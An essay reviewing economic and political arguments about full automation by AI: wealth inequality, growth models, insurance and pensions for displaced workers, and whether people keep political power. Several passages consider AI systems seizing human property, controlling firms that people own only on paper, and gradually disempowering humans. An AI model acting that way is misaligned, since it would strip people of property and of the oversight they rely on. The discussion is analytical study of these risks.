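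In a hypothetical example, one family has $1 million and another has $100 million. Both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth and have no other income. The first saves half its income and the second saves 90 per cent. After 50 years, the first family has about 11 times its original wealth, but the second is about 650 times as rich as the first, up from 100 times. If the second family also earned 12 per cent instead of 10, it would be nearly 1,500 times as rich.

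Wealth in the United States is already much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a report that has since gone offline.) If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same rate of return, income would become as unequal as wealth. Its Gini coefficient would then be 0.75, higher than the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

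They expect the actual figure to be higher, because people own different kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes, and an old house near Kansas City does not help produce robots. Company shares are a better claim on an automated economy. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public stock that households hold, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent and the poorer half own 1 per cent. This distribution has a Gini of at least about 0.9, and probably well above that, because ownership within the top 1 per cent is also very unequal.

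Many of the fastest-growing companies are not listed on the stock market, and small savers mostly cannot invest in them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. So far, founders without much money have been able to overtake old fortunes by starting such firms. If AI systems start them instead, people without much money will lose that opportunity too.

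Trammell and Patel may overestimate how much better the rich will invest. They accept that AI might make it easier to value private firms or to pool small savings, and cheap AI advice could help a nurse more than it helps a billionaire who already employs good advisers. But even if everyone earned the same returns, the difference in saving rates in the example above would be enough to widen the gap more than sixfold.

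They think that only steep, internationally coordinated taxes on capital could prevent extreme inequality, and that people could keep a say in government even when nobody needs their labour.

### Poor countries

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to labour that poor countries have but use inefficiently. A poor country can quickly make its workers more productive by importing existing machines and methods, while rich countries have to wait for new inventions.

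Full automation would remove this advantage. A robot factory would produce as much in Germany as in Ethiopia, so access to workers would no longer be a reason to build it in Ethiopia. Each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. A country that started with one-twentieth as much capital per person as another would continue to have about one-twentieth of the other's income per person.

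Natural resources could help some countries, as oil has helped the Gulf states attract data centres. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, so the effect would be limited even if the poorest countries owned all of them. Foreigners already own some of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The loss of catch-up growth is perhaps the most serious part of the argument. The United States could tax its rich to support Americans without capital, but Bangladesh cannot tax shareholders in California. Bangladeshis would depend on foreign generosity or on capital they had built up beforehand.

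### Would capital really get everything?

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share of income could rise greatly but thinks Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that it would reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for workers, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also find that even as automation approaches completion, capital receives all income only if a further condition holds.

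Albrecht doubts that capital would keep growing. People invest only if the return covers the loss in value of their equipment and pays them for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year, mainly because newer hardware is better, and savers might want another 3 per cent. Capital could then keep growing only if the return stayed above 33 per cent however many machines already existed. Otherwise, growth would stop, with capital's share of income at perhaps 50 to 80 per cent.

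Rapid obsolescence holds back investment less than this suggests. Old chips lose value quickly because the same money now buys better ones, so an investor who replaces them also gets more for each dollar. Slower investment could also hurt workers, because investment holds wages up in Korinek and Suh's model. With Albrecht's 33 per cent in their simulations, capital grows by 8.5 per cent a year instead of 18, and automation less than half as fast as before is enough to make wages collapse. Workers could end up with a larger share of a smaller economy and lower pay. Even if Albrecht is right that capital's share stops at 80 per cent, labour's share would be about a third of what it is now.

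Reliance on workers' savings, which help pay for investment today, might also slow automation. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it could run short of money. Edhan and Hellman use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income of machines and other capital are enough on their own to pay for further automation. After that, falling wages would no longer slow automation.

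### Whether the owners would be people

Trammell and Patel's conclusion also depends on assumptions from outside economics. It requires that people survive and keep control of advanced AI, that courts keep enforcing property rights however much one person owns, and that governments redistribute little. People must also remain the main owners of capital and be able to manage it sensibly when AI systems understand the economy far better than they do. Doubts about these assumptions make the argument less useful as a forecast, but they do not refute it, because Trammell and Patel present it as exploring what follows if Piketty's model applies.

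The assumption about human ownership looks especially weak. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital. Rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and people who cannot tell which ones matter have no reliable way to buy a share of them all. AI systems would know more, and if they could own property and reinvest everything, their wealth would outgrow that of human savers. A law against AI ownership might help, but people could own companies on paper while AI systems made all the decisions. Almost all income could then go to capital without making any group of people rich.

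If people do keep both ownership and control, some critics would ask why the inequality matters, since someone who is 11 times richer may not care that somebody else is 1,000 times richer still. This is a reasonable argument for a family that starts with $1 million. But about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and high returns would do nothing for them unless wages or transfers gave them something to invest.

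## The view that fast growth and secure property are enough

Some futurists accept that machines will drive wages below what a person needs to live on, but still expect people to live well. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live on their investments, because an economy of copyable machines would grow so fast that modest savings would become fortunes. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought they could live on pensions that robot-run companies would fund through their taxes. Hanson's plan relies on property law and Moravec's on taxes and elections, so neither needs a new social order.

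### Workers that firms can copy

Hanson (1998) announced his growth model on a mailing list. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents the full version, which adds together people (H) and machines that can replace them (U), as Korinek's formula does, and treats ordinary computers, which complement people, as a separate input. While computers are expensive, nobody builds replacements for people, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build both ordinary computers and replacements for people until the two earn the same return, and from then on wages fall with the price of computers.

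When growth is steady, its rate in the model is

g = (a + hn + cp) / (1 − k − c)

where a is the growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters measure how much output depends on human work (h), on computers (c) and on all other capital (k). Hanson sets a at 1 per cent, n at 1.5 per cent and k at 0.5. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. Before machines can replace people, h is 0.25 and c is 0.02, so the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards h is 0 and c is 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

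Part of the jump comes from the numerator, which becomes five times as large because most work now improves as fast as computers do. The denominator also halves, because the economy can use its output to make more workers.

If wages halved every two years along with computer prices, a $60,000 salary would drop to $1,875 within a decade, while output grew about 90-fold. People's incomes could still rise quickly if they kept a constant share of the capital.

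If customers want human service enough to keep h at 0.05, as Imas might expect, output doubles every 27 months and wages rise with it. Growth also depends on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved only every ten years, the formula would give growth of about 12 per cent a year, with output doubling every five and a half years. That is still faster than any large economy has grown for long.

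### The age of em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applies this reasoning to mind uploads, which he calls ems. Engineers would scan a brain, model each kind of brain cell and run the result on a fast computer. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people. Competition among copies would hold their pay close to the cost of the hardware, energy and cooling they need. Hanson expects the economy to double about every month.

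Hanson bases the estimate partly on a historical pattern described in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The hunting economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15. Each change of era sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson says another such change would bring doubling times of a week to a month, although his own figures give three weeks to three months. Two changes are little evidence, and he calls the method a weak clue in his book.

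Reviewing Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that zoning, regulation and scarce resources would limit growth, and says he would be amazed if ems (brain emulations) even doubled today's rate. In an exchange Caplan published as *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Hanson answers that people could have used the same argument to rule out the jump from farming to industry. Caplan replies that an economy doubling every month would have to clear new obstacles at an accelerating pace. Building permits and court cases would have to move more than a hundred times faster. That seems possible only if ems handled them, in which case people would depend on ems for justice as well as income.

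In a talk about the book, Hanson says all humans would have to retire at once. They would start out owning all the capital, so as a group they would get rich very quickly. But he adds that people who own little besides their ability to work, and have no insurance or sharing arrangement, would run out of money and "starve".

### What a small saver would get

Suppose a household puts $10,000 into a broad stock fund that grows in step with the economy. After the economy has doubled five times, that investment is worth $320,000, while a household that started with nothing still has nothing.

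Even the first household's prospects depend heavily on how long five doublings take, because it must cover its living expenses in the meantime. The last column below gives the savings that would let a household spend $20,000 a year, at constant prices, without ever shrinking its fund.

| The economy doubles every | $10,000 becomes $320,000 after | Savings needed to spend $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
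| 16 years | 80 years | $460,000 |
| 18 months | 7½ years | $43,000 |
| 1 month | 5 months | $2,400 |

With monthly doubling, a few weeks' wages invested early enough could support a household indefinitely. With doubling every 18 months, a household with $10,000 and no other income would run out of money in about seven months, despite earning far higher returns than investors can expect today.

Very fast growth also makes it cheap to help people who own nothing. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a year in which investments grow 1,000-fold. Someone who received $50,000 from the state and invested half would have $25 million a year later, but only if the state made that first payment.

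The type of asset also matters. Alexander prefers shares to bonds, which pay a fixed sum however much the economy grows. He also prefers broad index funds to bets on AI companies, because IBM's shareholders were not the main winners of the computing revolution. Trammell and Patel expect privately held firms to capture much of the growth, in which case even a broad fund could lag behind the economy.

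### Insurance against mass automation

Hanson proposes a kind of insurance for people without much capital in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. He tentatively suggests defining the insured event as a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years, before a set date. A financial firm would take a diversified fund of shares, bonds and property and split each unit into two claims. The first would become a full unit if the event happened, the second would become one if it didn't, and the losing claim would be worthless. Workers would buy the first kind, and investors who consider mass automation unlikely would buy the second. Because the fund backs both claims, nobody would have to trust an insurer to stay solvent through the upheaval.

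If a unit costs $100 and the first kind of claim sells for $5, a worker can buy 200 claims for $1,000. If the event happens, the worker owns 200 units, which would cost $20,000 today and would probably be worth far more by then if share values have soared.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that would replace only one year's wage. Replacing the wage permanently would require a payout of about $65,000 if the economy then doubled every 18 months, and the insurance would cost $650 a year. If the economy kept doubling every 16 years, the payout would have to be about $690,000, and the insurance would cost nearly $7,000 a year. So an ordinary worker could afford the insurance only if automation brings the explosive growth that Hanson expects.

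His definition of the event also has gaps. Participation could stay high during mass unemployment if people kept looking for jobs, and it could stay high if people kept working for a tenth of their old pay. A collapse that took 15 years might not count. A better definition could fix some of these problems, but Hanson warns that regulations may forbid selling such claims to workers. He suggests that technology firms could buy them for their employees, and cities for their residents. When he wrote the proposal, he had not persuaded any of the people he knew who worried about AI to pursue it.

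### Pensions from robot companies

In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec shares the Triple Revolution committee's worry that people without jobs could not buy what machines make. He adds that service jobs would not solve the problem, because they depend on customers who earn money in industries such as farming and manufacturing, and the robots replacing those workers would not buy services such as haircuts. Shareholders would still have dividends to spend, but Moravec doubts that a majority with the vote would put up with "non-working hereditary capitalists".

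He proposed building on America's Social Security system. The government would top it up with taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age until everyone received a pension from birth. Robots would have no vote, and engineers would build company law into their software so that the robots would want to obey it. Voters' main job would be to protect their pensions.

Moravec's view is further from Hanson's than it first appears. In an interview with the artist and writer Dike Blair, Moravec called redistribution "the only answer", despite what he described as his free-market reflexes. He developed the idea in his book *Robot* (1999), in which people would own companies "only nominally", as The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reports. Their security would come from the tax and from the laws built into the machines. When a *Wired* interviewer told him in 1995 that such a system seemed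 unstable, Moravec agreed, according to an extract preserved by Elon University. He said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that controlled them. Even then, the retirement might not last, since Moravec's preview of the book says tame superintelligences could support people "for a while" before humanity fades away.

The tax could also fail by driving companies away. Moravec expected this to happen in communities that taxed too heavily, and he thought poor countries could catch up by offering lower taxes to companies that no longer needed a trained workforce. Trammell and Patel draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Moravec's strategy would work only for countries that could attract a factory and still tax it enough to live on, and every other poor country could try to undercut them. Moravec told Blair that international rules would have to protect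 countries that could not protect themselves.

Elon Musk has made the best-known prediction of this kind in recent years. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would eventually make jobs unnecessary and would bring a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. Hanson's retirees own shares, and Moravec's have a legal claim on company taxes, but the phrase "universal high income" leaves open who would pay and why they would have to keep paying.

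### Things that growth cannot multiply

Machines can make more of most goods, but not more land. Hanson himself expects robots a few millimetres tall to crowd into cities and pay rents too high for most humans to live there. Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old objects to become much more valuable for the same reason.

If output grows 32-fold and landowners keep the same share of income, land prices also rise about 32-fold. The household with $320,000 can then buy about as much land as it could with $10,000 before the boom. It can afford far more manufactured goods but is no closer to owning a home. A tenant on a fixed pension would do much worse, and if land's share of income rose, even households with company shares would fall behind. People could move to cheaper places, and Hanson promises only that they could live comfortably "somewhere", but developers of solar farms and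 data centres also look for cheap land.

### Whether machines would respect human property

A portfolio is worth something to its owner only if those who could take it choose not to. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins by arguing that machines able to take a person's property gain by doing so if the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. Retired people produce little or nothing, so they are safe only if taking their property is costly.

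Hanson thinks law could deter machines from seizing human property. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree cares less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they obey the law and leave other people's property alone. If machines settle disputes among themselves under the same law that protects humans, they cannot rob humans without putting their own contracts in doubt. Today's workers could also seize pensioners' savings, and Hanson thinks they refrain partly because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone uses.

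Workers also expect to grow old, whereas ems would not expect to become human. Hanson replies that ems would retire too, because their minds would become inflexible after perhaps a century of work, and that retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same way as people. This is a fair answer for copies of human minds, but it is much weaker for other kinds of AI, because a system that its owner switches off and replaces has no retirement to protect.

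Machines might also find ways to dispossess people without weakening the property law they use among themselves. In the 19th century the United States took most Native American land while its courts kept enforcing settlers' titles. A tax that applied equally to every landowner could have the same effect. If the tax were as high as the rent a data centre would pay for the land, people who only lived on their land would have to sell.

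Caplan adds that ems would think so fast that many generations would pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he puts the risk at about 40 per cent a year, which implies about 100 generations a year. If ems ran a thousand times faster than people and a new generation came every 25 of their years, there would be 40 generations a year and the annual risk would be 18 per cent. That is still far too high for anyone planning a retirement, but Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent figure, and the true one could be much lower.

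Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He could say little about what would follow the age of em, which he expects to last only a year or two. Caplan is less worried than his arithmetic suggests, because he thinks people would choose to copy only the most docile minds. In that case, the machines' docility would keep human property safe, though Hanson considers the character of the machines less important than good law.

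## The view that people who are not needed will lose political power

Hanson and Moravec relied on courts and elections to protect people who no longer work. Some political theorists, economists and AI researchers doubt that these institutions would keep protecting people who are no longer needed. For about two centuries, governments have needed healthy, educated people to work, pay taxes and fight, and firms have needed them as employees. This gave people the leverage to demand schools, pensions and the vote. If machines did the work and the fighting, governments and firms would have less reason to invest in people. Rights and payments would then depend on habit and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

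### Democracy as a product of industry

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) pointed out that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Other trends that lasted about two centuries have reversed. Some Greek city-states came close to democracy for about that long and then lost it, and Europe's witch-hunts lasted about as long before they ended. Garfinkel thought there was about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. A reader objected that he had not counted how many such trends last and how many reverse, so odds closer to even would be safer. Garfinkel agreed that a database of historical trends would help.

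His economic argument doesn't depend on that count. *Is democracy a fad?* borrows a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democracy by what elites stand to lose from granting it and from refusing it. Landowners had much to fear from voters, because land is easy to divide among the poor. Industrialists had less to fear, because a car factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from some of the things voters wanted, such as schools. Refusing democracy was more dangerous for industrialists than for landowners, because workers lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could stop production by striking.

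Automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing, and machines might put down protests. Voters living on state payments might demand far more redistribution, since nobody could say that the rich had earned their money by working. Garfinkel describes the present, between industrialisation and automation, as a period that happens to favour democracy.

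With some made-up figures, the framework looks like this. An elite with an income of 100 has to decide whether to let everyone vote.

| Cost to the elite | Industrial economy | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes that voters would impose | 20 | 50 |
| Strikes, if the elite refuses | 10 | 0 |
| Revolt, if the elite refuses | 20 (a 25% chance of losing 80) | 4 (a 5% chance of losing 80) |
| Cheaper choice | Grant the vote, at 20 instead of 30 | Refuse, at 4 instead of 50 |

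Very fast growth could leave people well fed but without any say in government. If machines made goods so cheap that the elite could keep everyone comfortable for 2, it would be worth spending that to remove a risk that costs them 4, but still not worth granting a vote that could cost them 50.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people. Such countries tend to serve their people badly, which is known as the "resource curse". Drago and Laine think AI would put every government and large firm in a similar position. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the organisations' hold on power, through elections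 or revolt. An "intelligence curse" begins when AI brings in the money instead.

Imas hopes that parents will go on wanting human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that they will, but worry about who would fund the schools, because a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to do so. They also expect countries to compete, so a country that taxed AI companies to pay for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, could fall behind a rival that let the companies reinvest the money.

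They think the curse would be worse than the one oil brings. Oil runs out, so even a dictator has some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to run ministries, police the streets and serve in the army, but AI could replace those people too. Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, adds that AI would make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge.

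This account's weakness is that it treats a government rather like a business with customers. Politicians in a democracy want to win elections, and a pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's. Drago and Laine accept that this matters and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. So their argument is strongest for dictatorships. It applies to democracies only if people also lose the vote or their votes stop deciding much.

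### Losing power without anyone taking it

That further step might not require a coup. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 to contrast with the sudden loss of human control that many writers on AI risk had described. In their scenario, firms replace workers because their competitors do, and governments hand decisions to AI because it decides faster and better. AI companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more profit. A state funded by taxes on those profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented.

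Culture could also drift in ways that harm people. In the past, a movement that made its followers unproductive or got them killed tended to die out. If machines did all the productive work, a society could adopt harmful beliefs without becoming poorer or weaker. Losing control of the economy, government or culture would make it harder for people to keep control of the others, and in the end even ministers and company owners might have no real control.

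*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply to the paper, accepts that most citizens could lose their influence this way but doubts that everyone would. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own capital, and their spending would shape what AI produced. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) had been solved, they could ask an honest AI system whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The reply's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

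For someone who owns nothing, it may make little difference whether a few people hold all the power or nobody does. The distinction matters more for finding a remedy, because a small group that still has power could choose to share it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and access to AI that could help solve it. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues instead that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. The case for acting early seems stronger, because people might not discover that strikes no longer work until they call one. But an early law would only partly solve the problem, since a later government that felt no pressure from its citizens could repeal it.

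### Concentration and collapse

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes the bleakest version of this view in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. He expects governments to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data because they fear losing to a rival country. The companies then buy up their suppliers. They can also raise prices for customers that have dismissed their workers and cannot operate without AI. A company that supplied much of another country's thinking work could withdraw that work, which would have the effect of a national strike.

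Carvalho accepts that cheap AI would weaken this part of the argument. He wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, and he thought the release had made a less concentrated industry more likely. But people could become unnecessary even if thousands of firms sold AI.

He illustrates this with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes on its profits and wages, and spends the rest on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and run its household. It would then need no workers or customers, and the state would have no sales to tax. A feudal lord could never have done this, because he needed peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to protect them. In practice, the family would probably still need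 to buy things such as computer chips and medicines from other owners, but owners who traded only with each other could still do without everyone else.

Carvalho also argues that people could become less capable as machines improve. When Google DeepMind's coding system AlphaCode went from matching the median contestant in programming competitions to beating 85 per cent of them, school students had less reason to learn to code. If fewer students learn, the same system might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving. The loss of skill could spread, because people learn skills and work habits from those around them.

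The closest precedent he finds is the destruction of indigenous societies under colonial rule. Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families and suppressed religious rituals, hunting, fishing and traditional political institutions. Many communities could no longer keep up their old way of life and had great difficulty joining the new economy.

The colonial comparison is weaker on the collapse of skills than Carvalho suggests, because colonial governments did much of this damage on purpose. His other example, Japan's samurai, may be closer to what automation would do. The samurai lost their status and much of their tradition in the 19th century because conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them, but most found another way to live. The colonial case is more instructive about power, because the settlers who took Native American land mostly had little use for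 its owners' labour, so the owners had little to bargain with.

### Why elites extended the vote

The main historical support for this view comes from the spread of voting rights in 19th-century Europe. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in 2000 that elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. Promising them money would have been simpler, but elites could easily have broken that promise once the unrest ended. The vote gave the poor a lasting way to enforce it.

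The explanation that elites granted the vote because revolt was dangerous can support either side. It implies that institutions can outlast the threat that created them, since the vote was meant to protect the poor even when revolt was unlikely. But elites might take the vote back if revolt became easy to suppress.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a related explanation in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies than their rivals. If he is right, automation would remove that advantage, and countries that ignored their citizens would no longer fall behind.

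Neither explanation covers every case. Garfinkel says that Acemoglu and Robinson's account can't explain many historical cases by itself, and that it leaves out culture. India introduced universal suffrage around 1950, when most Indians were farmers and most could not read, and it has held competitive elections ever since, apart from a break in the 1970s. Carvalho mentions rivalry within the elite as another reason for reform.

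Being needed has also never been enough to give people power. Lords depended on their peasants, and plantation owners on the people they enslaved, yet neither group could vote. Unlike them, industrial workers could organise and stop working without being killed for it. There is much less evidence about whether people can hold power without being needed, because few societies have been in a position to find out.

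### The evidence from oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this view, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations. The first is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. The second is that these governments can spend more on internal security. The third is that growth from oil may not bring the social changes that usually favour democracy.

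Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in history, religion and neighbours as well as oil, and any of these might explain why it is not a democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2009), Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, which rules out any cause that stays the same over time. In the version published in 2011, they also criticised earlier studies for covering too few years. Using data going back to 1800, they found that growing dependence on resources neither undermined democracy nor made transitions to it less complete.

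Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, split the same data by period and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that a pronounced resource curse had existed since about 1980. According to *The Big Oil Change*, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments there gained control of it in the 1970s, and oil became an obstacle to democracy only when the money went to the state.

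The evidence is too mixed to support a general rule that governments abandon people whose taxes they do not need. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of the several measures of democracy they used. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning, who found that in Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies.

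If Andersen and Ross are right, a state that gets its money by collecting a large share of the profits from AI is the kind of state that can most easily ignore its citizens. Yet collecting that share is the obvious way for the state to support people who have lost their wages.

Norway has avoided this outcome despite having oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and it had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press before anyone found oil there. Its state-owned investment fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine consider Norway hard to copy because few countries have institutions that good. But most rich democracies are more like Norway in 1970 than like Saudi Arabia, which is a reason to expect them to do better than the average oil state.

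The Gulf states show that autocracies can also spend oil money on their citizens. *Position* says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and both had autocratic rulers who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, down from 263.

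Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Rulers who had reason to fear a revolt, as Oman's did, built a welfare state to calm their people. Omanis therefore did not depend wholly on the sultan's kindness, even though he did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can withdraw such benefits later, and that AI could make revolt much less of a threat. Foreign workers do much of the labour in the Gulf but have even fewer rights than its citizens, which is another sign that people can be needed without having power.

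### Whether support can last without bargaining power

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, examine the worry that a UBI would rest on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state keeps paying people whose work has become nearly worthless. They think this worry may be too fatalistic, because almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, including disabled people, the very poor and above all the old.

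This is good evidence that a state can support people who don't work, but those people have some allies. Old people vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. Disabled people have relatives who work and vote. If nobody's labour were worth anything, these allies would also lose their economic leverage and have only their votes. But fast growth would make supporting people more affordable. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also expects that growth and capable governments may soften the effects of AI in advanced democracies.

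Trammell and Ho explain how support could continue even if only the rich had power. A rich person who cheats on his taxes today faces a legal system that other taxpayers pay for. Those taxpayers keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. As long as everyone expects the rule to hold, nobody gains by breaking it alone.

But the same logic would also hold a less generous pact together. Suppose ten owners each pay 10 in tax, of which 8 supports everyone else and 2 pays for courts and police. No owner can safely stop paying alone. But if all ten agreed to pay only the 2, each would save 8, and the courts could enforce the new rule just as well. Trammell and Ho see the danger most clearly when the pact relies on voluntary giving, which a shock or a renegotiation among the rich could upset. A tax is safer mainly because the people who receive the money can vote on it,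 so the pact also depends on democracy surviving.

Trammell and Patel think people can keep political power even if they are not needed for production. They argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which may be widely shared even when useful work is not. AI might, for example, let more people make biological weapons. They do not want anyone to be able to devastate the world, but they think a society could deliberately leave people with enough power to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym to stay fit once work is no longer physical.

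Trammell and Ho are right that power does not have to come from work, but threatening destruction is a poor replacement for a strike. Strikers can stop one factory, reach a deal and go back to work. Releasing a virus would kill the people making the demand along with everyone else, and the person most willing to release it would have the most influence. The danger would also give governments a strong reason to watch everyone closely. The less violent forms of power that Trammell and Ho consider, such as giving citizens direct control over some of the machines, are more promising.

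Trammell and Patel also point out that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, and that reason would disappear. Many voters also regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The early part of the transition is therefore especially important, because voters would have more reason to demand a share and would still have the power to get it.

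### Automated police and armies

A ruler who wants to crush a protest today needs thousands of people to obey orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If each of 1,000 officers had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing an order, at least one refusal would be almost certain. If ten people with the same chance of refusing could command an automated force of that size, the chance that none refused would be about 90 per cent. One refusal seldom stops a crackdown, but refusals often spread, and robots would not follow an officer who changed sides.

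Carvalho cites work by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China already respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. A government that can identify organisers early may never have to order anyone to fire on protesters. China also exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies.

These systems therefore weaken several of the replies. They would reduce the fear of revolt that made Oman's rulers generous, and they could prevent citizens from using whatever disruptive power they still had. Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army would make revolutions much easier to suppress. A democracy could reduce the danger by dividing command of the machines among several institutions, or by requiring the machines to reject unlawful orders, much as Moravec wanted robots with the law built in. It would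 have to do this before anyone had sole control of the machines.

### What to watch for

The two sides make different predictions about governments that come to rely on AI for their revenue and security.

| What to measure | If power depends on being needed | If votes and norms are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Health care for adults without jobs, as taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Gets worse compared with what the country can afford | Keeps up |
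| Payments to people without jobs | Grow more slowly than output, or come with new conditions | Grow with output |
| Concessions after protests in places with automated policing | Rarer than in similar places without it | About as common |
| Elections | Fewer people can vote, or the results change less | Still decide who governs and how much they redistribute |

Cuts to health care would be better evidence that people are losing political power than cuts to job training, which any government would make if there were few jobs to train for. A general decline of democracy would also be weak evidence, because 42 countries were already becoming more autocratic in 2023, before AI had displaced many workers. As with oil, the most useful comparison would be between each country and its own past, as its revenue from AI grows.

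Good results in the first few years would not disprove this view, because institutions can last for decades after the conditions that produced them have gone. A better test would be whether people without jobs can stop a government from cutting their support.

Gradual disempowerment also predicts that even the people in charge would lose control. One sign would be if a minister wanted to overrule an AI system that assessed taxes or ran the power grid, but found that nobody could operate the service without it.

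## The view that the change should be slowed or steered

If people lose their bargaining power once machines can do their work, their best chance to protect themselves is before that happens. Many people who reach this conclusion want to "slow AI down", but the phrase covers three policies. A government could steer inventors towards tools that make human work more valuable. It could use taxes or laws to slow the replacement of workers. Or it could slow or ban the development of AI. A country could adopt any one of these without the others. For example, it might ban superintelligence but still let firms dismiss every clerk whose job today's AI can do.

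### Why speed matters

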